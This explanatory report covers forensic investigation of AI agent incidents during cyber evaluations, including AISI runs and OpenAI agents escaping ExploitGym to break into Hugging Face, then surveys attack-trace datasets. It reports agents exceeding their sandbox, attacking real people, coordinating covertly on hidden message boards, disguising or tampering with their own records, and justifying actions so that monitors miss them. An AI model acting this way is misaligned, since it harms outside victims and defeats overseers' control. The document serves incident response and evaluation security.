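AISI worked out what had happened from the transcripts, searching all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading. *AI Security Incident Case*, a summary by the security vendor NSFOCUS, puts the total at more than 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 per run. Some of what AISI found would have been very hard to see from outside. In one run, the agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and agents in later runs found and used what it had left there. A flow log would have shown several machines connecting to GitHub, but only the text shows that the agents were cooperating.

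The transcripts also gave AISI a record that was independent of what remained on GitHub. After a member of the public warned that the proposed code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anyone who relied on the public page after that would have been misled about the original proposal.

Other questions needed records from the other end of the connection. GPT-5.6 Sol made a server in its evaluation environment reachable from the public internet. A transcript can record this, but server logs or network records are needed to show whether any outsider contacted the server. OpenAI reports that the set-up did not work and that there is no evidence of a real query. In another case, according to The Hacker News, an agent's malicious code ran in at least 53 of GitHub's temporary containers. AISI had no sensors inside those containers, so any full account of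 the effects would depend partly on GitHub's records. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted.

At first, AISI couldn't tell whether the agent knew that it was attacking real people. Its August analysis had only summaries of the model's reasoning, which contained conflicting evidence. Shortly before proposing the malicious code, the agent had concluded that GitHub was probably real.

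AISI later obtained the full reasoning and used the transcript in an experiment. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the history up to just before the agent submitted the malicious code and had it compacted into a summary. They edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied the results of its tool calls, so nothing reached the internet. With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. Yet with only about four edits, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

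This is strong evidence against a simple misunderstanding, in which the agent would have stopped if it had been given the facts. It is weaker evidence of what happened in July, because the continuations began from an edited summary in a simulated setting. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it too often suspected that it was in a simulation.

The agent had also misread network records. It connected a second developer with the exercise because his email domain matched an entry in its machine's DNS cache, a list of names the machine had recently looked up. In the follow-up study, a model was asked whether the maintainer was real. The strongest sign it cited that he belonged to the range was a set of DNS entries showing that a machine there regularly contacted GitHub. Järviniemi and colleagues class this as an invalid inference, and human analysts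 can make it too. Many machines contact GitHub, and a lookup shows only that a machine requested a name, not why.

#### The changes to monitoring

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run, and a review of how it designs evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that all three are in place and that most evaluations can resume. It describes these changes as one phase of continuing work.

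According to The Hacker News, AISI was building a monitor in which a second model reviews each proposed action before the scaffold executes it. AISI concedes that this is difficult in a cyber range, because permitted and forbidden actions both look like hacking. Relying on the agent's own reasoning would add another difficulty. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a similar incident with Mythos 5, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model had reasoned its way to a justification. The Tor alert did not depend on what the agent believed or wrote.

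The controls on internet access should make the network records more informative too. An allowlist, a list of the only sites an agent may contact, had been in AISI's backlog since April, behind building harder ranges. It would spare analysts from deciding whether each unfamiliar connection is suspicious, as they must when access is open, because any attempt to reach an unlisted site would be a violation that a flow record is enough to establish. An allowlist helps less with a site like GitHub, which agents may need for downloads but which also accepts uploads. Evaluators would have to host copies of the tools on their own server or inspect the contents of the traffic.

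AISI has also scanned stored transcripts from about 40,000 past runs, containing almost four million messages, in case the same behaviour had gone unnoticed before.

Three US agencies have since published similar advice. Their document of 16 October 2026, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, recommends a strict allowlist and a monitored gateway for any remaining access. It also advises operators to check that the monitors and logging work before restarting agents after an incident. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) recommends that evaluators preserve enough network telemetry and transcripts to identify a violation promptly.

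Monitoring leads to a prompt response only if somebody acts on the alert. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) reconstructs what happened at OpenAI in the weeks before its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. By 26 May, an internal team had seen agents leave one another messages on a server meant for software packages and gain internet access they were not supposed to have. On 27 June, monitoring detected port scanning, a search for services that a machine exposes to the network, but OpenAI did not stop the evaluation. The activity later caused an outage, after which responders removed the compromised server and revoked the credentials. OpenAI then resumed cyber evaluations before it had connected the separate warnings.

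## How are the records joined into one timeline?

Each record of a run identifies actions differently. The transcript has the identifier of the tool call, host telemetry has a process number, and network telemetry has only addresses, ports and times. To build a full trace, an analyst has to match the entries that describe the same action. Evaluators can make this nearly automatic if they prepare the range before the run. Otherwise the analyst has to infer the matches afterwards, as the investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did.

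### Matching by time alone

The obvious method is to match entries by time, and an invented example shows how badly it can work. Suppose 20 agents work at once, each in its own copy of a range, and all the copies share one gateway with a network sensor. In one run, tool call 31 starts a script, which runs for 38.7 seconds and opens three connections through the gateway. Meanwhile, unrelated connections arrive at the sensor at an average rate of 0.5 a second, nearly all of them from the other 19 runs. An analyst who selects every connection that began during the tool call should expect to pick up this many unrelated ones:

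0.5 × 38.7 = 19.35

So about 22 connections match, and about 19 of those matches are false. Subtracting 19 from the total gives a rough count of the script's connections but doesn't show which ones they are.

Giving each run its own network address excludes connections from other machines, but the agent's own machine may still check for updates while the script runs. If it checks once every 100 seconds on average, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.39. The analyst would usually find only the right three connections, but would sometimes find a fourth and then need process records to identify the update check.

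Inaccurate clocks lead to more false matches. If the sensor's clock could be wrong by five seconds in either direction, a cautious analyst adds five seconds to each end of the window. On the shared gateway, this raises the expected number of false matches from 19 to 24.

### Aligning the clocks

Computers normally correct their clocks against a time server. A closed range can't reach the public ones, so evaluators need a time server inside it, and every machine should use it, including the sensors and the computer that runs the scaffold. Even then the clocks may differ. Evaluators often reset a range by restoring its virtual machines from a saved state, and a restored machine's clock may resume from the time of the save and stay behind for a while.

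An analyst can measure the disagreement from events that appear in two records. In the table below, the scaffold sends five short commands to a machine, and the machine logs the start of each.

| Command | Scaffold's clock | Machine's clock | Difference (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00:05.10 | 14:00:07.41 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 14:02:40.00 | 14:02:42.28 | 2.28 |
| 3 | 14:05:12.50 | 14:05:14.85 | 2.35 |
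| 4 | 14:07:30.20 | 14:07:40.04 | 9.84 |
| 5 | 14:09:01.70 | 14:09:04.00 | 2.30 |

The median difference is 2.31 seconds, so the analyst subtracts that amount from the machine's times. The mean, 3.82 seconds, would be a poor correction for any of the five commands. Command 4 raised the mean by starting late, perhaps because the machine was busy.

The median still includes a small delay, because the machine starts each command slightly after the scaffold sends it. The scaffold also logs when each result comes back, and the command must have started before then, which limits how long the delay can be. If the result of command 1 came back after 0.20 seconds, the machine's clock was between 2.11 and 2.31 seconds ahead. Quick commands give the narrowest range, so it helps if the scaffold runs a trivial one every few minutes.

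Regular checks also catch drift. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts in a million gains 1.7 seconds a day, or 2.4 seconds over a run of 34 hours. Analysts should put the corrected times in a new column and keep the originals, so that others can redo the correction if it is wrong.

### Identifying the run

Evaluators should give each run its own identifier before it starts, even when several runs attempt the same task, and attach that identifier to every record they control. If runs reuse network addresses, the evaluators also need a table showing which run had each address and during what period.

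Records are much harder to join when agents share an account. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, many research workloads used the same credential for Artifactory, the internal service from which agents fetched software packages. The account name in the service's log therefore couldn't show which agent made a request. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July for security reasons, but separate credentials would also help analysts.

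### Following a tool call to its connections

The scaffold can link a tool call to the processes it starts by sending the call's identifier to the machine as an environment variable, a named value that a process normally passes to its children. If host telemetry captures the variable, each process is labeled with its tool call. A program can drop or change the variable, so analysts should also follow the parent identifiers in process-creation records back to the shell the scaffold started.

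These links matter most when a script acts long after the call that started it. Suppose tool call 12 starts a background script at 14:02 and returns in 0.3 seconds. The script waits 40 minutes, then contacts another machine. By then the agent has reached tool call 57, which lists a directory. Matching by time attributes the connection to call 57 and makes call 12 look harmless. The analyst could extend every window to 40 minutes, but on the shared gateway each window would then contain about 1,200 unrelated connections. The process tree links the connection to call 12 however long the script waits, because the process that opened the connection descends from the shell that call 12 started.

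The process tree can also fail to link a program to the agent that launched it. If the agent uses the machine's task scheduler to start a program later, the new process is a child of the scheduler. The analyst then needs other evidence of who created the task, such as a record of the process that wrote the scheduler's file.

The next step links the process to its connections. A host's connection record contains the process number, along with the protocol, two addresses and two port numbers that also appear in the network sensor's record. The machine picks a port at its own end for each new connection, so these five shared values together are nearly unique over a short period. Machines eventually reuse ports, but even a rough time is enough to separate two uses an hour apart.

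Some products record this link when the connection happens. According to NVIDIA (2026), its software for running agents in a sandbox, OpenShell, logs the destination, port and program for each attempted outbound connection, and whether OpenShell allowed it. A program's name is less specific than a process number, so if an agent ran two Python scripts at once, both would presumably appear as Python.

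When an agent logs in to a second machine, its processes there have a new parent, usually the log-in service. If the log-in record includes the source port as well as the source address, an analyst can find the matching connection and use it to identify the process on the first machine.

### Marking each link as certain or inferred

Some links between records are based on a shared identifier and others on a guess from timing, and readers can't tell which is which in the finished timeline unless the analyst marks them. For example, if the script from tool call 31 connects to a file server and somebody's session there opens a payroll file, the analyst might link the two events by a shared identifier or only by their timing.

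| Link | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call 31 to the script | The call's identifier in the process record | Certain |
| Script to connection | Same protocol, addresses and ports in both records | Certain |
| Connection to log-in on the server | Same source address, 0.2 seconds apart, no port recorded | Inferred |
| Log-in to opened file | Same session number | Certain |

The claim that tool call 31 opened the file depends on all four links, so the analyst should mark it as inferred. Longer chains are less likely to be right. If three links are each 90% likely to be right and their errors are independent, the chain is only 73% likely to be right. Even the label "certain" means only that the identifiers match, and it is reliable only if nobody altered the records.

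TryHackMe, a cybersecurity education site, has a training exercise with well-prepared records from six sources. The case is invented but modelled on the Hugging Face incident. The agent's trace is the master timeline, and its entries refer to the other files, so learners can find the matching evidence without guessing from timestamps. In a real evaluation, the scaffold and sensors would have to save the identifiers for those references during the run.

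### The Hugging Face incident

Nobody had prepared the records of the real incident this way. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they try to exploit software vulnerabilities. Agents escaped their isolated environment, used a compromised sandbox on an outside cloud service as a base, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, and Hugging Face had the logs from the machines they attacked.

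#### The victim's reconstruction

Hugging Face first described the attack on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its detection software flagged the intrusion by correlating separate warning signs. Hugging Face published a fuller account on 27 July. According to a summary by the Italian technology company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of security had produced signals, but nobody had connected them while the attack was under way. Both accounts can be true if the correlation succeeded only late in the attack.

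Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the method from the fuller account, whose title Willison gives as *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. While Hugging Face was shutting the agents out, it recovered some of their logs from the outside sandbox. It used these logs to identify shell commands and submissions to the sandbox's evaluation service, then correlated those actions with its own logs from its dataset-processing machines and public interface. The agents' logs gave the order of the attempts, and Hugging Face's logs helped show their effects.

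An analyst has to be able to read a log entry before matching it to other records, but much of the agents' data was encoded, so an ordinary search missed it. According to noze, such a search found only a quarter of the passwords and keys that the team recovered after decoding. Hugging Face first tried commercial models for the log analysis, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It instead used an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

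The reconstruction groups the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face could recover into about 6,280 clusters. The real total could be higher. The recovered actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, with 44% on 11 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face later corrected its wording about the length of the attack. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents spent only a little over two of those days inside Hugging Face's own systems.

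#### Commands and effects

A count of 17,600 actions is a poor measure of damage. Hugging Face said that most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026). Every destructive request that the agent sent to the company's cloud services also used a "dry run" setting, which checks what a request would do without carrying it out. An analyst who had only the text of the commands could easily mistake a failed action for a successful one, and one who overlooked the dry-run setting would report destruction that never happened.

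To prove that a command had an effect, analysts need evidence from the machine it was supposed to change. Hugging Face had some evidence of this kind. According to noze, the agents read an internal database but never wrote to it, and network flow logs rule out bulk extraction from it. Flow logs suit this question because copying a large database would produce a large transfer.

Checks made after an attack can miss changes that no longer exist. According to noze's summary, the agent opened a pull request (a proposed code change), yet Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches. OpenAI's report probably explains the apparent conflict. It describes an agent that modified a private repository and opened a draft pull request, which triggered an automated test. The pull request was later closed and its branch deleted, and none of the changes entered the main code. A review of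 what remained would find nothing wrong, even though the agent's code had run.

In another case in OpenAI's report, agents replaced a trusted file in Artifactory's cache in an attempt to get OpenAI's test machines to load it. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any other workload used the file. A timeline should treat the command, the replacement and the loading of the file as three separate events, of which OpenAI could establish only the first two.

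#### How the two investigations met

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity in Artifactory. OpenAI had no reason at first to connect the activity with the breach.

Shared identifiers connected the two organisations' findings on 20 July. Investigators at OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It also reported finding the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account on the outside service. Two organisations could plausibly see suspicious activity in the same week by coincidence, but they would be very unlikely to find the same credentials, hostname and account that way.

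OpenAI had correctly joined records earlier but gained little from it. After the port-scanning alert of 27 June, its staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. They then let the evaluation continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the message board's importance at the time, even after the outage in early July.

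### Recovering missing times

OpenAI let outside researchers read the transcripts. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from the AI safety group Redwood Research, who worked at OpenAI for six days in total. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

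#### From messages to tool calls

To check whether they had nearly all of the relevant transcripts, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and had AI analysis agents search the transcripts for the tool call that wrote each one. The agents found the exact tool call for 93 messages, only the likely author for six, and neither for the remaining one.

One of the six is a real case of the delayed script. A background process posted a message whenever a particular program ran, and this message appeared about 3.5 hours after the agent's transcript ended. Matching by time could not have linked it to any tool call in that transcript, but Wijk and colleagues found the call that had started the process because the transcript contained the command. They suspect that the agent was still running and that the end of its transcript is missing.

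In an earlier test with fewer transcripts, the analysis agents tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to their authors and found three. OpenAI then searched the same transcripts more carefully and found six. The result depends heavily on the search, so an author may still be in the data when an analyst finds no match.

#### From message counts to times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated these times from points where an agent happened to see the real time, such as when it asked the machine for the date or a website included the time in its reply. They accepted a time only if it came from a suitable tool result and fit the order of the transcript.

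For actions between two known times, they assumed that each message in the transcript took equally long. If message *a* occurred at time *t*ₐ and message *b* at time *t*_b, they estimated the time of message *i* as:

*t*ᵢ = *t*ₐ + (*t*_b − *t*ₐ) × (*i* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

Suppose message 200 occurred at 10:00 and message 220 at 10:10. Spacing the messages evenly puts message 205 at 10:02:30. If one of the first five steps was a scan that took eight minutes, and the other steps shared the remaining two minutes equally, the true time was about 10:08:25. The method works well when known times are close together, but its estimates can be badly wrong across longer gaps.

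To test the method, Wijk and colleagues hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. The researchers acknowledge that these figures make the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to occur in clusters and the test mainly measures errors inside those clusters.

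OpenAI then supplied exact times for 20 actions, ten with known times and ten with estimates. The known times were right to within a few seconds, and the estimates to within a few minutes. This check is more direct than the larger test, but ten estimates are too few to reveal rare errors of several hours. Wijk and colleagues expect some such errors near the start or end of transcripts and where known times are sparse. They also note that agents often learned the time through unintended internet access, so the estimates may well be worse for agents that stayed offline.

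The estimates are accurate enough to chart the attack hour by hour, but not to match an action to a single connection. About a tenth of the test errors exceeded one minute, so an analyst would need to allow at least a minute on each side of an estimate. At the rate in the invented example, that two-minute window would contain 60 unrelated connections.

A wrong time can also produce a false finding. The analysis seemed to show an agent tampering with its records before the message board existed. Wijk and colleagues now think the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or the event wasn't tampering.

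Timing was still useful when the researchers compared it with a base rate. On the evening of 9 July, one agent warned others to stop an experiment they were running on themselves, apparently because it was disabling them. Seven agents stopped running in the five minutes before the warning. No more than four stopped in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. This makes the agent's explanation more believable, but the researchers only inferred the link and did not have time to confirm it.

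#### Comparing the timelines

OpenAI's report has its own table of events, and its times agree closely with the reconstructed ones (all in UTC).

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agent finds Hugging Face credentials and shares them | 10 July, about 09:40 | 10 July, 09:41 |
| Hugging Face server first discloses internal data | 11 July, about 04:40 | 11 July, 04:38 |
| Agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 16:00 | 11 July, 16:07 |

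The agreement is encouraging, but the accounts are not fully independent. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from the companies' timelines, and OpenAI's report draws in part on their investigation.

Hugging Face and OpenAI give different times for the agent's activity in what appears to be the same outside sandbox. In Hugging Face's timeline, as noze summarises it, the agent was running commands there with full administrator rights from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's table lists the first command at 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator access at 11:34. The gaps are too long for ordinary clock error, and they probably don't come from a time-zone mistake, which would normally shift the times by whole hours. The most likely explanation is that the companies had different logs, since Hugging Face recovered its evidence from the sandbox itself. "First" in such a table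 may mean only the earliest action the investigator could find.

### What outsiders could establish

People without access to either company's logs could study the traces agents left on public websites. DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* describes a report by the startup Parse and other researchers, who found nearly a million shortened web links the agents created between 9 and 13 July. The links contained fragments of data that the agents chained together during the attack. The researchers first suspected, wrongly, that the agents had used Parse's own service, and then found the links by searching public links.

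The million links can't be read as a count of actions, and the message board's rows can't be read as a count of messages. The board's raw copy has about 1.2 million rows, most of which are pieces of files. When Wijk and colleagues reassembled the files, they counted just over 70,000 messages and files for the period they studied.

The Parse team could tell from the links that agents had tried to pass tests meant to keep out bots, and to search and download private messages from Hugging Face's internal Slack, but not whether they had succeeded. OpenAI's report adds that on 11 and 12 July agents confirmed they had working credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. This makes the attempt on the messages more serious, but doesn't prove that an agent downloaded any.

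*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) is another study by outsiders, and it covers agent activity beyond the Hugging Face attack. It uses the public reports of a service that opens submitted links in a browser and records what happens. The researchers identified about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, the earliest from November 2025. Services like this record the time of each request, which METR's transcripts lacked. But they don't record which run a request came from, and the target website receives the service's address instead of the agent's. The researchers therefore separated their evidence into higher and moderate confidence, and linked only some of the activity to groups of agents that others had attributed to OpenAI.

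collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports about 18,000 posts on public wikis by agents that described themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wikis' edit histories. One wiki keeps every edit longer than 64 characters and another keeps every edit longer than 100, so some short deleted pages cannot be recovered. The researchers believe these agents were not the ones that attacked Hugging Face. They also think OpenAI probably intervened, which is a reasonable inference because activity fell sharply a day after its employees learned of the posts. They acknowledge that OpenAI's internal reasoning records would reveal far more about what the agents were trying to do.

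Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, spent 48 hours on what the security company Asymmetric Security could learn from public data alone. They are careful to separate attempts from effects:

- Archived requests show agents looking for exposed configuration files on a climate data website. The team found no evidence that this worked.
- Requests to a test version of an Australian government health website did return data. As far as the team knows, all of that data was already public.
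- Some of the agents' methods left records erased or inaccessible, so the team could not rule out access to sensitive data elsewhere.

*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) combined the browser service's reports with a Portuguese web archive and found no case of agents obtaining non-public information. This is compatible with the Asymmetric Security team's caution, since a search of two public archives would miss anything that neither had saved. The missing evidence is mostly in the target websites' logs and OpenAI's transcripts. OpenAI told reporters it expects to take months to verify the cases and notify the affected organisations.

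## Which datasets of such runs exist, and why are so few public?

Few researchers will read OpenAI's transcripts or Hugging Face's logs, so most have to work with published data. Much of that data records attacks on computer networks, but hardly any records attacks by language models. *CAM-LDS* (Landauer, Hotwagner and colleagues, 2026) compares its dataset with 23 earlier ones. In the earlier datasets that contain attacks, scripts or people carried them out.

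CAM-LDS and *Windows-APT 2025 Dataset* (Mozaffari, Yazdinejad and Dehghantanha, 2026) also use scripts. An automated attack tool produced the *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate* (Sommestad, 2026). People carried out the attacks in LSPR24, which Dijk, Melella and colleagues (2025) released with *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation*. People also carried out the attacks in two datasets from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community: *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) EXP1* and *ReSCIND Phase 1 CTF* (2025), a competition also known as PsyberQuest.

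Three datasets do come from language models: the CAI Dataset, the logs that Happe and Cito (2026) released with *Cochise*, and the *GridStratLLM Dataset*, which covers attacks on a model of an electricity grid.

| Dataset | Attacker | Records | Labels | Size | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI Dataset | Language models working with users | Transcripts, some with reasoning | Type of prompt, assigned automatically | 230,935 logs, 18.07 TB | Partners and customers |
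| Cochise logs | Language models | Transcripts | Not stated | Not stated | Released with the tool |
| GridStratLLM | Five language models | Prompts, plans, reasoning, log messages, packet captures | Details from the attack scripts | 436 attacks | Listed in a public catalogue |
| CAM-LDS | Scripts | Attack commands, host and network telemetry | Technique used in each step | 34 simulations | Public |
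| Windows-APT 2025 | Scripts | Host and network telemetry | Attack techniques | 36 scenarios | Published |
| ADS-24 | Automated tool | Attacker's action log, host telemetry, network alerts | Attacker's action log | Two-hour episodes, April and May 2026 | Public |
| LSPR24 | People | Host logs and network telemetry | Malicious or benign traffic | Over 400 GB of traffic | Public |
| GAMBiT, experiment 1 | 19 people | Commands, keystrokes, network telemetry, self-reports | Techniques, as participants reported them | 722.8 GB | Online repository |
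| PsyberQuest | 26 people | Commands, keystrokes, host and network telemetry, self-reports | Checkpoints in three of four challenges | 1.3 TB | Public |

### Language models

The CAI Dataset is easily the largest set of language-model transcripts in the table, but only a small part of it may come from cyber ranges. For 428 days up to 25 May 2026, Alias Robotics collected a log of each session run on its agent framework, unless the user had turned this off. Mayoral-Vilches, who works at the company, sorted the web addresses in the logs by sector and found that only about 0.7% were sites for CTF challenges and training. Private laboratory addresses and those of real organisations were far more common, though some of the laboratories may have been ranges.

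People also took a large part in these sessions, sending an average of about 113 prompts per log, so an analyst can't credit the model with every decision. They may have contributed less than that average suggests, because the phrase "continue working" alone appears about 2.6 million times.

The number of logs probably also overstates the number of usable transcripts, because one of the four log layouts at first saved only each session's start, end and totals, and the conversation was stored elsewhere. Some of the other logs include the model's reasoning, but Mayoral-Vilches mentions no host or network telemetry. Simple automatic rules assign the labels, classifying 36.4% of the prompts as offensive and 4.4% as defensive.

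Cochise is much closer to a normal evaluation. It is a deliberately minimal agent for penetration testing (attacking a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). To help researchers compare models under the same conditions, Happe and Cito provide a common log format, a program that replays saved runs, and a collection of logs. Researchers can study these runs without paying for model calls or setting up the test network. The logs presumably show only the agent's side.

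Benchmark developers could also be a source of transcripts, since they run many models on the same tasks. Cybench, a benchmark of CTF-style challenges, supplies material for evaluation but no trajectories (records of an agent's successive steps) for training, according to Mayoral-Vilches. He was comparing training datasets, so Cybench's developers may still have published some transcripts.

Some sets of trajectories do not record real runs. Cyber-Zero has 9,464 trajectories that a language model simulated from published solutions to CTF challenges. No machine executed the commands, so no telemetry exists for them.

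The *GridStratLLM Dataset* comes closest to a public set of full traces. It records normal operation and attacks by five language models on a testbed that connects real equipment to a simulated electricity network with many small generators. The files include the models' prompts, plans and chain of thought, along with packet captures, log messages and readings from the control system. According to the catalogue entry, there were 436 attacks, 212 of them coordinated, in just over 24 hours.

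It is less clear whether the log messages cover processes and log-ins, as host telemetry from a cyber range would. The models also seem to have planned attacks that scripts then carried out, so the set may contain fewer individual commands than a transcript from an agent with a shell. Still, it would be wrong to say that no public set has all four kinds of record, though there may be none for attacks on corporate networks, the usual subject of a cyber range.

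### Scripts and automated tools

CAM-LDS has much better labels than language-model runs usually do. Landauer and colleagues wrote seven attack scenarios for a small company network of Linux machines. The scenarios contain 243 attack steps and cover 81 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The dataset has 34 simulations, but more than half are variations on a single scenario, which limits its variety.

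The attack software records the time and technique of each command, and the team used these times to match commands to log entries. To make this matching work, the team waited 15 minutes after the machines had started before attacking, left at least 15 seconds between steps, and kept everyone else off the network. These choices also make the data less realistic. CAM-LDS is good for learning what traces a technique leaves, but a detector that does well on it could still raise many false alarms on a busy company network.

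Windows-APT 2025 is roughly its Windows counterpart. Mozaffari and colleagues used scripted software to imitate known attacker groups in 36 scenarios, and recorded the activity with Sysmon and Wazuh, which collects and analyses security events.

None of the agents in the ADS-24 logs is a language model, although the dataset's description calls them "autonomous agents". The attacker is a tool called Lore, which chooses from a set of prepared actions. The defender is a policy trained by reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for success), a simple rule, or a policy that does nothing. Both operate on a fictional network of 37 machines in a range at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. In some episodes, simulated staff also send emails and open files, and the logs show how much this ordinary activity matters.

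Before the experiment, the team measured false alarms by running the network without an attacker. In each time step, the chance that the system wrongly reported a given attack step was 1.7% on average without simulated staff and 3.3% with them. Testing a detector only on a network without simulated staff could underestimate its false alarms by about half.

Sommestad also provides Lore's own log, which the defenders could not see. Like a transcript, it gives analysts a separate record of what the attacker did. They need it because the machine where Lore started had no event collector, and because in some episodes a bug stopped a machine's alerts when its traffic was blocked, even if Lore still controlled the machine.

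### People

Locked Shields is a yearly exercise in which teams defend the networks of a fictional country against human attackers. Dijk and colleagues recorded a "partners' run" held before the 2024 exercise. Over 31.6 hours they collected 20 million flow records and more than 6 million log entries, and labelled the traffic as malicious or benign. The attackers had 372 of the roughly 13,000 network addresses in the data.

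Traffic from those 372 addresses is easy to label. Traffic that an attacker sends through a defender's machine is harder to label because it comes from a legitimate address. Dijk and colleagues report that LSPR24 labels such cases more accurately than its 2023 predecessor. Agents that move from machine to machine in a range cause the same problem, and an evaluator who labels traffic only by address would miss most of their progress.

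IARPA's two datasets pair telemetry with the attackers' own explanations. They belong to a programme on whether defenders can exploit attackers' cognitive biases, such as a reluctance to abandon a failing plan. In the first GAMBiT experiment, each participant attacked a separate copy of a network of about 40 devices for two eight-hour days. IARPA recorded the participants' keystrokes, commands and traffic. The participants also reported every hour which techniques they had intended to use and which they had applied.

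PsyberQuest was a competition with four shorter challenges. Its dataset adds screen recordings, logs from Windows and Linux machines, and questionnaires from before and after the challenges. According to IARPA, the command histories have timestamps but the keystroke logs don't. To place individual keystrokes on a timeline, an analyst has to match them to the commands or the video.

Self-reports are the nearest human equivalent of recorded reasoning, but they are much sparser. A GAMBiT participant reported about once an hour, whereas a language model may write some reasoning before each action. The human data could still help analysts develop ways to compare stated intentions with recorded activity. GAMBiT also put certain subnets off limits, so analysts could use its packet captures to measure how often people break the rules of a range. That rate would be a useful comparison for the rule-breaking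 by agents, provided the instructions were equally clear.

### Reasons for withholding traces

#### Contamination and reusable attacks

Publishing a trace can make the range it came from unreliable as a test. A later model may be trained on the trace, or an agent may find it online during a run, as happened with the published solutions to Dante. Either way, the score no longer measures what the model can work out for itself.

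Mayoral-Vilches recommends that people who train on the CAI Dataset first remove anything that overlaps with the test questions of Cybench and three other benchmarks. He counts material as overlapping if it shares a sequence of 13 words or word pieces with a question, or if their estimated similarity is at least 0.7. This should catch copied text, but a trace can reveal a range's layout in different words. The filter also protects a benchmark only if the developers of later models apply it.

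Contamination is a good reason to withhold traces only while evaluators are still using the range. AISI keeps making its tests harder, so it may well have older ranges that it no longer needs to protect.

An attack recorded in a transcript remains just as reusable after its range is retired. Mayoral-Vilches suggests using multi-stage sessions from the CAI Dataset as "turnkey templates" for exercises in which security staff imitate attackers, but real attackers could use them too. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark with 12 penetration-testing scenarios, also acknowledges the risks of releasing material for automated attacks.

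Traces might do more harm by training other models, but the evidence is mixed. Mayoral-Vilches cites a study of a small model that learned from 1,000 traces and then practised with reinforcement learning. The model succeeded in 95.8% of attempts to gain higher privileges on Linux machines, within 1.7 percentage points of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. In another study, training on about 14,000 steps from expert solutions had no measurable effect by itself, but omitting it from a longer process that included reinforcement learning reduced success on one benchmark from 24.2% to 9.1%. Traces therefore seem most valuable to someone who also has an environment where the model can practise.

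Mayoral-Vilches defends his dataset partly by arguing that people were already producing these sessions, so collecting them does not change what attackers can do. This is hard to reconcile with his main argument for the dataset, that a shortage of expert trajectories is holding cybersecurity models back. If he is right about the shortage, a large public collection would help people build models for attack as well as defence, so his decision to restrict access makes more sense than his claim about attackers.

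#### Credentials and personal data

A scan of the CAI Dataset found 1,059 sessions containing at least one apparently real credential that a user had pasted into a prompt, and 1,758 containing the names of systems in live use. Each group is less than 1% of sessions, but a single working password can be enough for a break-in. Mayoral-Vilches recommends a procedure that recipients apply themselves to remove such details. He also notes that the same scan finds both kinds of leak in the released portions, so recipients apparently get the data with these details still in it.

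Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold logs from a closed range. Landauer and colleagues released their raw logs without anonymising them, because no human users took part and the company was fictional. But if agents reach the internet, their transcripts can pick up real people's names, messages and credentials, as they did in the AISI and Hugging Face incidents. Those runs are of the greatest public interest, but this data makes them among the hardest to release.

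#### Raw reasoning

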